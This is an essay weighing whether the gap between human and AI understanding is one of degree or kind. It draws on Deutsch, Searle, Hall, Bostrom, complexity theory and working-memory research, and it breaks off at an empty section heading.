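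Universality limits how far two minds can disagree about this. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. A result that Andrey Kolmogorov published in the 1960s implies that, for every $x$,

$$K_{\text{human}}(x) \le K_{\text{AI}}(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the instructions for emulating the AI. If the AI has a short description of some pattern in the gas, a person has one too, which consists of the AI's description plus those instructions. Nothing can therefore be perfectly orderly to an AI and pure noise to us. Unfortunately, the instructions might include the AI's weights, and then $c$ is the stack of paper 100 km high. The theorem guarantees that a description exists, and that a person with enough time could follow it, but not that it would be any use to them.

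LeCun also imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve and inserting a device that scrambles the fibres in a fixed but random way. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people, because cells in the visual part of the brain connect mostly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. Nobody has tested this prediction, but it is plausible. If an adult had a table of where each fibre went and a list of which fibres were on, they could unscramble an image by hand. At one fibre per second, it would take about 12 days. The person would then have done a computation that the visual system could not learn, although the visual system would be no better at seeing.

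Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, answer Hassabis directly in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that humans have either universal or general intelligence. They think it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, and that it would not matter much if they were, for the reason LeCun's count illustrates. Their doubt about Turing-completeness is reasonable for a brain on its own, which loses track of a long string of brackets, but it is hard to defend for a person with paper, who can follow written rules and check for errors.

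Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those. This argument assumes that the tasks have little in common. Somebody who learns arithmetic once can use it in accounting, carpentry and astronomy. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. How much energy generality requires therefore depends on how much structure real-world tasks share, which nobody can work out from the theorem.

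Hassabis is right that a person with enough time and paper could carry out any type of computation that an AI on ordinary chips can, but LeCun is also right that this tells us very little about what people can learn to do in a lifetime, or do well. LeCun's side has not identified a task that someone with unlimited time could not do. Goldfeder and colleagues expect AI to take on useful tasks outside the human domain, but they propose to measure its intelligence by how fast it acquires new skills, and a difference in speed is a difference in degree.

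## Whether being able to compute anything means being able to understand anything

Someone could carry out every step of an AI's computation by hand and still have no idea what it was about. The second half of Deutsch's case, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), is therefore about understanding. He argues that people are universal explainers, meaning they can create and understand any explanation that any being could understand. If he is right, an AI might find some explanations sooner than people would, but it could never have one that people were unable to understand.

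### The jump to universality

For Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The ancient Greeks blamed winter on the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter Persephone had to spend part of each year in the underworld. You could replace the sadness with anger, or the daughter with a son, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets less sunlight for half the year. You can't change the angle much without getting the length of the days wrong, and the same explanation implies that Australia has winter while Greece has summer.

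In steps, the argument about people goes like this:

1. Everything in nature has an explanation.
2. A being that can create explanations at all can create any explanation, given enough speed and memory.
3. People can create explanations.
4. People can therefore understand anything that an AI could understand.

Step 2 is surprising because most abilities come in degrees. Deutsch supports it with what he calls the jump to universality. By his definition, reproduced in Eliason's page of extracts from *The Beginning of Infinity*, systems that improve gradually tend at some point to gain a great deal of ability at once and become universal in some domain.

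One of Deutsch's examples is numerals. Suppose you have symbols for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and you write a number by repeating them. A million takes a thousand copies of the largest symbol. You could add a symbol for 10,000, but there will always be a largest symbol, and you will have to repeat it many times to write numbers far above it. If you instead use ten digits whose value depends on their position, a million takes seven digits and you can write any whole number. No other system can write more whole numbers, though some use more or fewer digits. A million takes 20 digits in binary and four in the Babylonians' base 60.

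Deutsch thinks that human minds have made a similar jump to universality. He is more tentative about this than his admirers sometimes are. He calls it a guess that every true AI would be a universal explainer, and allows that there could be intermediate levels of universality. He assumes there are no such levels because he knows of no good argument for them.

Deutsch (2019) also argues, following Popper, that all thinkers must create understanding in the same basic way, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. An AI would then have no method that people lacked. But two minds can share a method and still differ in what they can understand. A mind that can only make guesses from a limited stock of ideas may never arrive at the right one, however long it keeps guessing. Deutsch's argument works only if people can build any idea from their stock, as they can write any whole number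 with the ten digits, and the example of numerals doesn't show that they can.

Animals are an awkward case for a theory that doesn't allow for degrees of understanding. Patel asked Deutsch about a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, without ever having seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have formed a small theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a very sophisticated inherited program, which would make the next cat do the same in the same circumstances. He contrasted this with people around a campfire telling a story about a wolf, which he regards as the same sort of creative activity as explaining. Deutsch may be right about cats, but nobody has read the program he describes, and he could give the same answer about almost anything clever an animal did.

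### Explanation and magic

Deutsch's main argument for step 1 is a reply to Rees, who suspects that parts of reality are beyond what human brains can understand. If we only lack speed or memory, computers can supply it. If we lack something that no amount of hardware could provide, Deutsch thinks Rees is in effect claiming that the world is not explicable. To us, he argues, a realm that only superhumans could explain would be no different from one ruled by magic, and believing in it would be no better than believing the myth that Persephone causes the seasons.

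The argument assumes, without enough support, that if no human could explain something, it has no explanation. A dog will never understand why the vet gives it injections, but vaccination isn't supernatural. The dog can also learn many regularities in its world, such as which car journeys end at the vet's. Similarly, people might understand most of physics but never understand one part of it. They could measure what happened there, and perhaps predict it, without knowing why, even though it still followed laws.

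A more modest version of the argument is better. "It's beyond us" is a bad explanation of any particular failure, because people can say it about anything, and have said it about problems that were later solved. Deutsch told Patel that his own theory is philosophical, so no experiment could refute it, but that anyone who thinks a problem is insoluble should explain why. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving, with arguments others can check, that certain questions are undecidable. Deutsch doesn't think even undecidability would stop us from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could evaluate, physicists could call it $f(x)$ and study its properties, though they would be unable to make some predictions.

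This is good advice for researchers, who should keep trying, but it is weaker evidence about what human minds can do. A mind with a permanent blind spot might be unable to explain why it had one, so we would roughly expect to have no explanation whether or not human minds have such blind spots.

### Following rules without understanding

The Ackermann function shows how far apart computing and understanding can be. It takes two whole numbers and has three rules:

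$$A(0,n)=n+1$$
$$A(m,0)=A(m-1,1)$$
$$A(m,n)=A(m-1,\,A(m,n-1))$$

The third rule turns $A(1,1)$ into $A(0,A(1,0))$. The second rule turns $A(1,0)$ into $A(0,1)$, which is 2 by the first rule. So $A(1,1)$ equals $A(0,2)$, which is 3. A patient child could work this out, and much larger cases too, without knowing what the function was for.

Someone who understands the function notices that $A(1,n)$ is always $n+2$, that $A(2,n)$ is $2n+3$, and that $A(3,n)$ is $2^{n+3}-3$. Each row repeats the operation of the row before, so addition leads to multiplication, multiplication to powers, and powers to towers of powers. They can therefore see that $A(4,2)$ is $2^{65536}-3$, a number with 19,729 digits. The child would never reach that number, because the rules only add one at a time and the universe will not last long enough for that many steps. So a person can compute something without understanding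 it, and can also understand something that they could never compute by following the rules.

Deutsch agrees that computing and understanding are different. In his earlier book *The Fabric of Reality*, he wrote that understanding depends on having the right concepts and theories, not on knowing many facts. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity is fairly simple, yet it covers more planetary motions than anyone could list. Deutsch also has a rule of thumb that if you can't program something, you haven't understood it. This makes the ability to program something necessary for understanding it, but doesn't imply that anyone who can run a program understands it.

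Rees argues against Deutsch in the Confluence essay *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*. He accepts that any process is computable in principle, but denies that computing something gives "insightful comprehension" of it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape produced by a very short recipe. To test a point $c$, you start from zero and keep squaring the result and adding $c$. If the results stay within bounds forever, the point is in the set. Rees says that nobody who had only the recipe could picture the shape as they can picture a square. This is true, but picturing isn't the only kind of understanding. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the set, including that it is all in one piece, which is hard to see from the picture.

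The philosopher Searle (1980) gives a more famous example in *Minds, Brains and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes in the rule book, follows the instructions and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. The room seems to the people outside to contain a Chinese speaker, but Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers.

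The idea has precedents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. In 1948 Turing described a chess program that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 Russian story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

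Searle concluded that no computer understands language merely by running a program, since a computer has nothing that the man in the room lacks. The most common answer is the systems reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts that Searle heard this reply when he presented the example to AI researchers. They agreed that the man doesn't understand, but said that the whole system, made up of the man, the rule book and the symbols, does.

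Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Several philosophers have answered that there would then be two minds in one head. If somebody asked the man in Chinese what he had for breakfast or how tall he was, the answers would reflect memories and opinions that came from the program rather than his own, and he would have no idea what they were.

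The systems reply concedes that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese. In a letter that Daniel Dennett quoted in The New York Review of Books, Searle objected that all the paper in the world adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain, and Dennett answered that nobody claims it does. Now suppose that a person emulates a superintelligence by hand, and it works out a new theory of physics. On both views, doing the arithmetic doesn't make the person understand the theory. Searle's view implies that nothing else in the room understands it either, while the systems reply allows that something else might. A few critics think that the man might understand Chinese and that our intuitions about such a strange case are unreliable, but this is weak support for the claim that a person could understand everything an AI could think.

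The person following the rules could also stop to study the program, change a symbol to see what happens, look for patterns, and ask the emulated mind to explain itself. They might learn a lot this way, as people have learned to read dead scripts. But they would then be relying on their ability to explain things, and the argument from computation can't settle whether that ability is universal, which is the point in dispute.

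### Hall's case for a universal level of learning

Hall's 2007 paper approaches the same problem through learning and begins with three arguments against the idea that any mind could improve itself without limit.

One argument against a learner of unlimited generality is that every animal we know of learns up to a ceiling. Humans may have one too, because much of our learning, such as a child's learning of language, runs through set phases and then stops. Another argument is that attempts to build such a learner had failed. The programs that came closest, AM and Eurisko, started well and then stalled. This was a fair point in 2007, but it is weak evidence about later systems. The remaining argument is about inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some patterns over others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow to be useful, so any usable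 learner has limited generality.

On the other side, Hall cites a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised, which has no such ceiling. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and trusts shorter programs more. If $U$ is a universal computer and $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits, the weight of some data $x$ is

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}.$$

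A program of 10 bits gets a weight of about a thousandth, and one of 20 bits about a millionth. After a long run of 010101, the short program "repeat 01" outweighs programs that list the digits so far and then do something else, so the method predicts another 0. Solomonoff proved that the method eventually picks up any regularity that a computer could produce. No computer can run it exactly, because some programs never finish and there is no general way to tell which. Hall hopes that real learners can keep getting closer to it, with no fixed level at which they have to stop.

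Hall mentions in a footnote that the method could not be complete if a computer could run it, and the reason also counts against the idea of a topmost learner. For any predictor that is an ordinary program, we can build a sequence by repeatedly having it predict the next binary digit and writing down the other one. The sequence follows a definite rule, yet the predictor gets every digit wrong. Every such learner therefore has patterns that it will never predict, but that another learner with a full copy of it can produce. If thinking is computation, this includes people. They might still understand the sequence, though, because "It's always the opposite of what I would guess" is a clear explanation, even for someone who goes on guessing wrong. So there may still be a highest level of understanding, even though no learner is best at predicting everything.

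Hall also argues from how unusual humans are. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but by Hall's account their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Hall thinks such a large difference in results needs a qualitative explanation, and that a general ability to learn would provide one. This argument has two problems. First, Adler's superficial differences in kind show that a small difference in degree can have dramatic effects once it passes a threshold. Second, modern humans also went through very long periods with little innovation. Deutsch makes a related point in the 2019 essay: if evolution had favoured early thinkers for their ability to innovate, progress would have been rapid from the start. If thinkers can go for ages without inventing much, a lack of inventions doesn't show that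 Neanderthals lacked a general ability to learn.

Hall also uses the scientific community, his main evidence for universality, to answer the argument about inductive bias. A person may spend a whole career with the wrong bias and never notice, but a community contains people with many different biases. Sooner or later one of those biases will suit the problem, as Alfred Wegener's did when he proposed that continents drift. Hall adds that if we can build one machine with human-level intelligence, we can build a community of them.

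Hall has much weaker evidence for suggesting that the average person falls just short of universality. Hall estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and says this fits with the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers. But only about one person in 260 scores that high on the usual scale, so the figures don't match well, and Hall concedes that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate.

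If the suggestion is nevertheless right, science as a whole is rather like Searle's room. The community could have a theory that no member understood, because each had worked on only one part of it. Hall's conclusion that "we can learn" would then be true of humanity in the way that "the system understands Chinese" may be true of the room. That would be little help to an individual who wanted to follow an AI's explanation.

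### The LessWrong debate

DragonGod's view that humans are universal learners, with no higher level above them, is close to Deutsch's. DragonGod attributed this universality to human software, because you can't teach an ant what a Turing machine is, but admitted to having no rigorous definition of universality. The replies on LessWrong in 2022 contain some of the best informal arguments on both sides.

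Some commenters argued that because people 20,000 years ago had much the same mental abilities as people today, our ancestors built civilisation almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as they were able to. On this view, we are probably about as stupid as a species can be while still building one, and there is no reason to think we are near the top. DragonGod replied that we may well be the dumbest universal learners, but we would still be universal. This reply is reasonable as far as it goes, since the first computers were very poor by modern standards but could already run any program that fitted in their memory. The evolutionary argument is strong evidence that minds could be much more capable than ours, but it doesn't establish whether the difference would be speed and memory or something else.

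DragonGod also asked for examples of problems that humans could never solve, arguing that we should at least be able to describe them. One commenter suggested working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Somebody pointed out that people do this in the game Foldit, and the reply was that AI systems do it much better. But a person with unlimited time could carry out the AI's calculation, so this case is like chess. The example leaves open whether the AI has some insight into proteins that people couldn't have.

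The most vivid objection was a thought experiment in which a vastly superior being puts you in a simulated universe, with eternal youth, unlimited resources and every book ever written, and tells you that there is a way out. The exit isn't hidden, and a superintelligence would find it quickly. You may bring in other people, but nobody smarter than you. Would you ever get out? One commenter admitted that they wouldn't, and proposed having a great many descendants in the hope that one of them would be clever enough. This amounts to giving up the claim that each individual is universal. But the thought experiment can't show that people have such limits, because it assumes that some minds can see the exit and others can't.

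### Where universality would begin

Differences in intelligence among people are harder to dismiss than hypothetical ones. They prompted one of DragonGod's critics to ask where on the IQ scale universality begins. If there is no clear starting point, an AI might have more universality than any human.

Patel put a version of this to Deutsch, citing a national survey of adult literacy in which between 21% and 24% of Americans were at the lowest level. People at that level couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could have come up with the theory of quantum computing.

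Deutsch said that the quarter of the population who can't read a driving licence could understand quantum computing, in the sense that matters. Some people have brain damage so severe that they can't do what an ape can, and they would need their hardware repaired. But he argued that a quarter of the population is far too many for brain damage to explain, so the difference must be in their software, meaning the ideas and interests they have acquired. He compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of his own relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, and they soon spoke languages they had never expected or wanted to learn. Quantum computing would take more learning than a language because it belongs to a culture of physics, mathematics and logic, but Deutsch sees no barrier in principle.

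This puts the line below almost everyone, which answers the question about IQ. It also has some merit. Two centuries ago most adults in the world couldn't read, and now most can, though human brains haven't changed significantly. A reading survey can't show whether someone who reads poorly is unable to learn or was never taught properly.

But the reply has two weaknesses. First, healthy children everywhere learn whatever language is spoken around them, so we have excellent reason to think that a person who doesn't speak Mandarin could have learned it. We have no such evidence that nearly everyone could learn quantum computing, let alone invent it. Hall notes that plenty of people reach a limit in mathematics or programming, while a few polymaths have no trouble with any field. Second, Deutsch's universality was already supposed to be a property of software, since he thinks that even an ape's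 brain could run a human mind. Attributing the difference to software therefore doesn't tell us whether a person's existing software, if it isn't ready for an idea, can always rewrite itself until it is.

Patel also brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half in response to some feature of the child's appearance. He meant this only as an illustration, but it is a poor explanation by his own standard, because you could change the ages or the feature and it would work just as well. The twins' scores suggest that genes affect how well people do on a timed test, but they don't show that the person with the lower score could never understand something the other one could.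 To find that out, somebody would have to teach people who badly wanted to learn, with no time limit, and see whether any of them still couldn't understand.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue on the book's website that generality "admits of degrees" and reject the idea of a single jump. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play only chess. The methods behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, also worked for chess and Atari video games. Mice can learn a maze, and people can learn far stranger things. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two newcomers to a town, one who memorises the route to each shop and one who studies the map. The second is slower at first but can then find her way anywhere in town and even plan a new street. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality.

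Their examples show that there are degrees of generality below the human level, which Deutsch could accept. Finite automata also vary in what they can compute, yet nothing computes more than a universal machine. More relevantly, Wolfram observes in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that artificial neural networks seem to have passed one threshold of ability after another as they grew. He asks what new kinds of ability might appear in a network much larger than a human brain. This pattern fits better with several steps than with a single jump, although all the thresholds so far may be steps toward the human level.

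The comparison with computers is also the weakest part of Deutsch's case. Turing could prove that one machine can compute anything the others can because he had an exact definition of a machine. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of an explanation, so nobody can prove that a being that understands some explanations can understand them all.

An AI that made a great discovery might provide better evidence. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a test in which a future model solves quantum gravity and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch agreed that passing this test would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. The test would also show whether people could follow the explanation. If the model's theory correctly predicted every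 experiment, but generations of physicists never understood why, even with all the help they wanted, Deutsch could still say that they needed more time. It would be much harder to believe him, though.

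## When less speed and memory amounts to a limit, and whether tools remove it

A person who would need 32 million years to work out an AI's reply by hand can do it in principle but not in practice. Computer scientists call a problem computable if some program would eventually solve it, and feasible if a program could solve it with an amount of time and memory that somebody might actually have. Nearly all the problems people want to solve are computable, so the important question is which are feasible. Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that philosophers have neglected feasibility.

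Complexity theory measures how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, $n$. The school method for multiplying two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the length of the numbers quadruples the work. Finding a number's prime factors is much harder. The fastest method that Aaronson cites takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, and much of the encryption on the internet relies on this difference in difficulty. Theorists call a method efficient if its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, and inefficient if they grow exponentially. Aaronson admits that the rule has absurd exceptions, since a method that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient, but says it usually agrees with what works in practice.

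Some of the gaps are so large that Aaronson treats them as differences in quality as well as quantity. For example, you can read a 400-page book, but not every possible 400-page book. Adler would have called such a difference superficial, because a threshold on a single scale explains it.

Some tasks would take too long for humans and AIs alike. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to von Neumann about a machine that looks for mathematical proofs of up to $n$ symbols. It could try all of the roughly $2^n$ strings of symbols, but for $n = 1{,}000$, Aaronson notes, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before it finishes. To separate humans from AIs, a limit has to be on a task that is feasible for an AI but not for a person.

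### More speed or a better method

Suppose you try to divide a set of weights into two equally heavy piles by testing every possible division. Each weight can go in either pile, so $n$ weights give $2^n$ possibilities. For 40 weights that is about 1.1 trillion, which would take 13 days on a machine that tests a million per second.

Now make the machine a million times faster. Every extra weight doubles the work, and $2^{20}$ is about a million:

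$$2^{n+20} = 2^{20} \times 2^n \approx 1{,}000{,}000 \times 2^n.$$

In the same 13 days, the new machine can therefore handle 60 weights, only 20 more. A hundred weights would take it about 40 billion years. A person who tried one division per second for 80 years, without sleeping, could handle 31 weights. A supercomputer that tried $10^{18}$ per second for a year would do over ten quadrillion times as much work but could handle only 84.

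A better method achieves more than the extra speed did. It splits the 60 weights into two groups of 30 and lists the total of every possible selection from each group, about a billion totals per group. It then sorts both lists and goes up one and down the other, looking for two totals that add up to half the weight of the whole set. The original slow machine could do this in less than a day if it had room to store two billion numbers.

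Sorting is itself a good example. Suppose a clerk has a list of a million names to put in alphabetical order. They could go through the whole list to find the first name, cross it off, go through the whole list again to find the next, and so on. That takes $n^2$ steps, or a trillion. They could instead write each name on a card and treat the cards as a million piles of one. They merge the piles in pairs, so that they have ordered piles of two, then four, then eight. Merging is easy because the next card is always at the top of one of the two piles. Each round handles every card once, and 20 rounds are enough. The work falls by a factor of

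$$\frac{n^2}{n \log_2 n} \approx \frac{10^{12}}{10^6 \times 20} = 50{,}000.$$

At one step per second, the first method takes 31,700 years and the second, merging, takes less than eight months. A clerk using the second method would finish before a machine using the first, unless the machine was more than 50,000 times as fast.

The vehicle analogy leaves all this out, because the car and the bicycle use the same roads and differ only in speed. A better method is like a tunnel through a mountain range, where a bicycle can easily beat a car that takes the pass. People can also learn methods they didn't invent, as when a clerk learns to merge piles in five minutes. So if an AI is better than us because it has methods that fit in a few pages, we can learn them, and only the difference in speed is left. But we can't learn its methods if they consist of a trillion numbers and have no shorter description.

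People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Aaronson mentions Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles, whose solutions are easy to recognise. The P versus NP problem is whether every puzzle of this sort also has an efficient method for finding the solution. It is still open, though nearly all complexity theorists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, a fast enough AI could find many things that a person could confirm in an afternoon but would never have found. This supports the view that the difference is one of degree, but only mildly, because you can confirm that a Sudoku grid is correct without knowing how anyone solved it.

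Complexity theory can also make limits look more serious than they are, because many of its results are about exact answers to the hardest cases. The travelling salesman problem that Deutsch mentions is hard in this sense, but a delivery firm is usually happy with a route 2% longer than the shortest one, which takes far less computation to find.

### Whether quality is only speed

Better methods are one reason to distinguish a faster mind from a better one. The three forms of superintelligence in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) reflect this distinction. *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group that Katja Grace started that year, summarises them. A speed superintelligence is like a faster human. A collective superintelligence is a group that is especially good at work its members can split up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do things that humans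 in practice can't, even if it is no better or faster at the things they can do. The post compares the three forms to baking cakes faster, baking more of them and baking better ones.

More intellects are usually a poor substitute for faster ones. According to the post, if you want to find a fact on the internet, running ten times as fast gets you there ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel are only a bit quicker than one. A member of the group went further about science, noting that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. This member had counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of at least 1,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries, and one who worked on graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon,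 described how each publishable experiment had to be harder than the one before. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and we can't tell from the counts which is right.

Bostrom also claims that each form could eventually build the other two, so all three have the same "indirect reach". For instance, a very fast human-like mind could spend thousands of subjective years on AI research and design a mind of higher quality. This is plausible for minds that can do AI research, but Hall's chimpanzees couldn't do it at any speed. We also can't infer much from indirect reach about what a mind can understand, which is what "reach" means in the dispute about degree and kind. Engineers regularly build systems whose workings they can't follow, and the fast mind might design a better mind whose thoughts it couldn't follow.

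One member of the reading group asked whether quality superintelligence is a separate form at all or just radically faster, since a human can slowly carry out any computation. Another replied that gradually making a system faster gradually reduces the time every task takes, while gradually making it better can cause the time for some tasks to drop suddenly.

The reply's example was the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. For a long time, efficient methods could guarantee little more than half of the best possible number of links, and guaranteeing a result within 15% of the best required something like exhaustive search. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that guarantees about 88% of the best. On large networks, their method greatly reduced the time needed to get within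 15%, but not the time needed to get within 5%.

A third member pointed out that speed can often substitute for quality. Repeating an experiment many times, for example, can lower the error rate, which looks like better quality. A plain medical trial can be as reliable as a cleverly designed one if it has more patients. Both views are partly right. You can express an improvement in quality as time saved on any single computation, but the saving might be nothing for one task and a factor of a trillion for another, so no single number describes it. It is misleading to call a mind merely slow if it would need to run a trillion times faster to make up for one missing idea.

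### About four things at once

So far, memory has meant storage, and paper is a good substitute for that. People also have a working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment and has much tighter limits. In the 1950s the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can hold about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything treated as a single unit, such as a digit or a familiar word. Cowan (2001) reviewed a wide range of evidence in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* and put the limit at three to five chunks. Psychologists still argue about the number. In 2024, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella) compared a model with four units and one with seven.

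People may lose track of how things fit together rather than lose the things themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and then tested them on one word from the list. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but when they were wrong they usually chose another word from the list, and very rarely one that hadn't been on it. So they had remembered the words but forgotten which went where.

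This matters for reasoning, which depends on how things relate. Halford, Wilson and Phillips, in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, give the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Its nine words are all easy, but you have to work out at roughly the same time who saw, who met and who slept. They suggest that people can handle a relation between about four variables at once, and call this a soft limit.

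*How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known test of the idea. The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to reading this kind of data. They were given bar graphs of made-up results about everyday topics such as cake. Suppose people rate fresh chocolate cake at 7 and frozen at 6, but fresh carrot cake at 8 and frozen at 4. Freshness then adds one point for chocolate and four for carrot, so its effect depends on the flavour, which is a two-way interaction. If the three-point difference between these effects shrinks to one when the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. Each extra variable doubles the number of bars, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

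The participants had to choose the wording that made a description match the graph. Because more complicated interactions also involve more bars and text, the researchers compared them with pairs of simpler ones, such as one three-way interaction with eight bars against two separate two-way interactions with eight bars in total. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way interactions. According to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), some participants said of the four-way problems that "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

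The exact number depends on whether you count the outcome, here the rating, as a variable. Halford, Wilson and Phillips do in their earlier paper, so a three-way interaction already has four variables. When the researchers asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, 10 said two-way, 14 said three-way and 6 said four-way. Still, in both results the limit is surprisingly low for people with this much training.

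The experiment doesn't support Halford's claim, made to the university, that people would be unable to understand a world with five dimensions. Mathematicians work in five dimensions all the time by writing each point as a list of five numbers. Anybody with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction. You subtract the 32 bars in pairs to get 16 differences, subtract those in pairs to get 8, and continue until you have one number, after 31 subtractions in all. The participants would have known what that number meant, even though they couldn't see it in the graph. At worst, this limit is psychological closure, in which people can state and use a true theory but have no intuitive grasp of it.

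An AI might well be able to hold hundreds of variables at once, where we hold four. That would be an enormous difference in degree. It might also be partly a difference in speed. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) describes a hypothesis, more than 40 years old, that people can hold as many items as they can run through in a short, fixed time. If that is right, a faster mind would automatically hold more.

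### Whether people can chunk every idea

People get past the limit on working memory mainly by chunking. Most people can't hold the digits 149217761945 in mind, but they can easily remember them as the years 1492, 1776 and 1945. Chunking doesn't seem to enlarge working memory. *Contributions from Long-Term Memory Explain Superior Visual Working Memory Performance* reports that people remember pictures of meaningful objects better than simple shapes because they get more help from long-term memory, not because they hold more items at once.

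Concepts can be chunked in the same way as the digits. Halford and colleagues give the example of velocity, which is distance divided by time and so a relation between three things. Once you are used to it, you can treat it as one thing, like the position of a needle on a dial. You can then define acceleration as the change in velocity over time, treat that as one thing too, and define force as mass times acceleration. You never have to hold more than four things in mind at once. But you can't see inside a chunk while you use it, so you have to unpack velocity again to work out what happens to it when the distance doubles and the time halves.

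The other way to get around the limit is to work through a problem in steps. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this maddening when they try to take it in all at once. But counting back five days from Friday shows that the day before yesterday was Sunday, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

Some relations can't be split into simpler ones without losing information, and Halford and colleagues have a test for this. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, and Mark plays soccer at the park. You can store this as two lists, one of who plays which game and one of where each game takes place. Combining the lists gives back exactly the original facts. Now suppose Mark also plays soccer at the school. The lists then imply that John plays soccer at the school too, which is false, so you have to store person,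 game and place together.

The same thing can happen with more than four variables. Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of its five switches are on. Knowing the state of only four switches doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, so no set of shorter lists can capture the rule. But the rule is easy to understand, because you can go through the switches one at a time and keep track of whether the count so far is odd or even. Each step involves only the previous result, one switch and the new result.

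This method works for any computation, because every computation breaks down into NAND operations with two inputs and one output. A limit of four variables therefore never stops anyone from computing something in steps, but the steps may not mean anything to the person. We already have the concept of "odd so far", whereas a large AI's calculation could have a million intermediate results, none of which corresponds to anything we have a word for.

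Halford and colleagues add that you have to represent how a problem fits together before you can invent the steps for yourself. If it has too many interacting parts, you need someone to teach you. So the limit of four might stop people from discovering an explanation without stopping them from learning it. An AI that can hold the whole problem at once could teach them, or its designers could limit it to solutions people can follow. *An alternative to the black box* describes a system that learns strategies for scheduling jobs, and cites the four-variable limit as a reason to keep each strategy to a few simple questions, such as whether the current job is late.

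The Rubik's cube shows what such a translation might lose. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) notes that computers can solve the cube from any position in at most 20 moves, with the help of gigantic lookup tables. The fastest people take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a short booklet and has intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. The 20-move solutions have little underlying structure, so they offer nothing to chunk. You can follow every turn and see no reason for it except that nothing shorter works. But a lookup table doesn't understand the cube better than people do, so the computer's better performance gives no reason to think we are missing an insight.

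To show that humans can't understand some ideas, someone would need to find an idea that has enough structure for an AI to understand but can't be divided into parts that humans could learn. *Are Human Brains Universal?* describes hypothetical abstractions too large for a human brain, which would qualify. Nobody has produced a clear example, though a person would have trouble presenting one.

Another limit is that chunking takes time. People learn a chunk by using it repeatedly, and Griffiths points out that everything a person learns has to fit into less than a million hours of experience. If an idea depended on 10,000 new chunks and each took an hour to learn, learning them all would take about five years of full-time study. A million chunks would take 500 years. So even if people can chunk every idea, some ideas may take longer to learn than any one person has.

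### Fitting a motor to the bicycle

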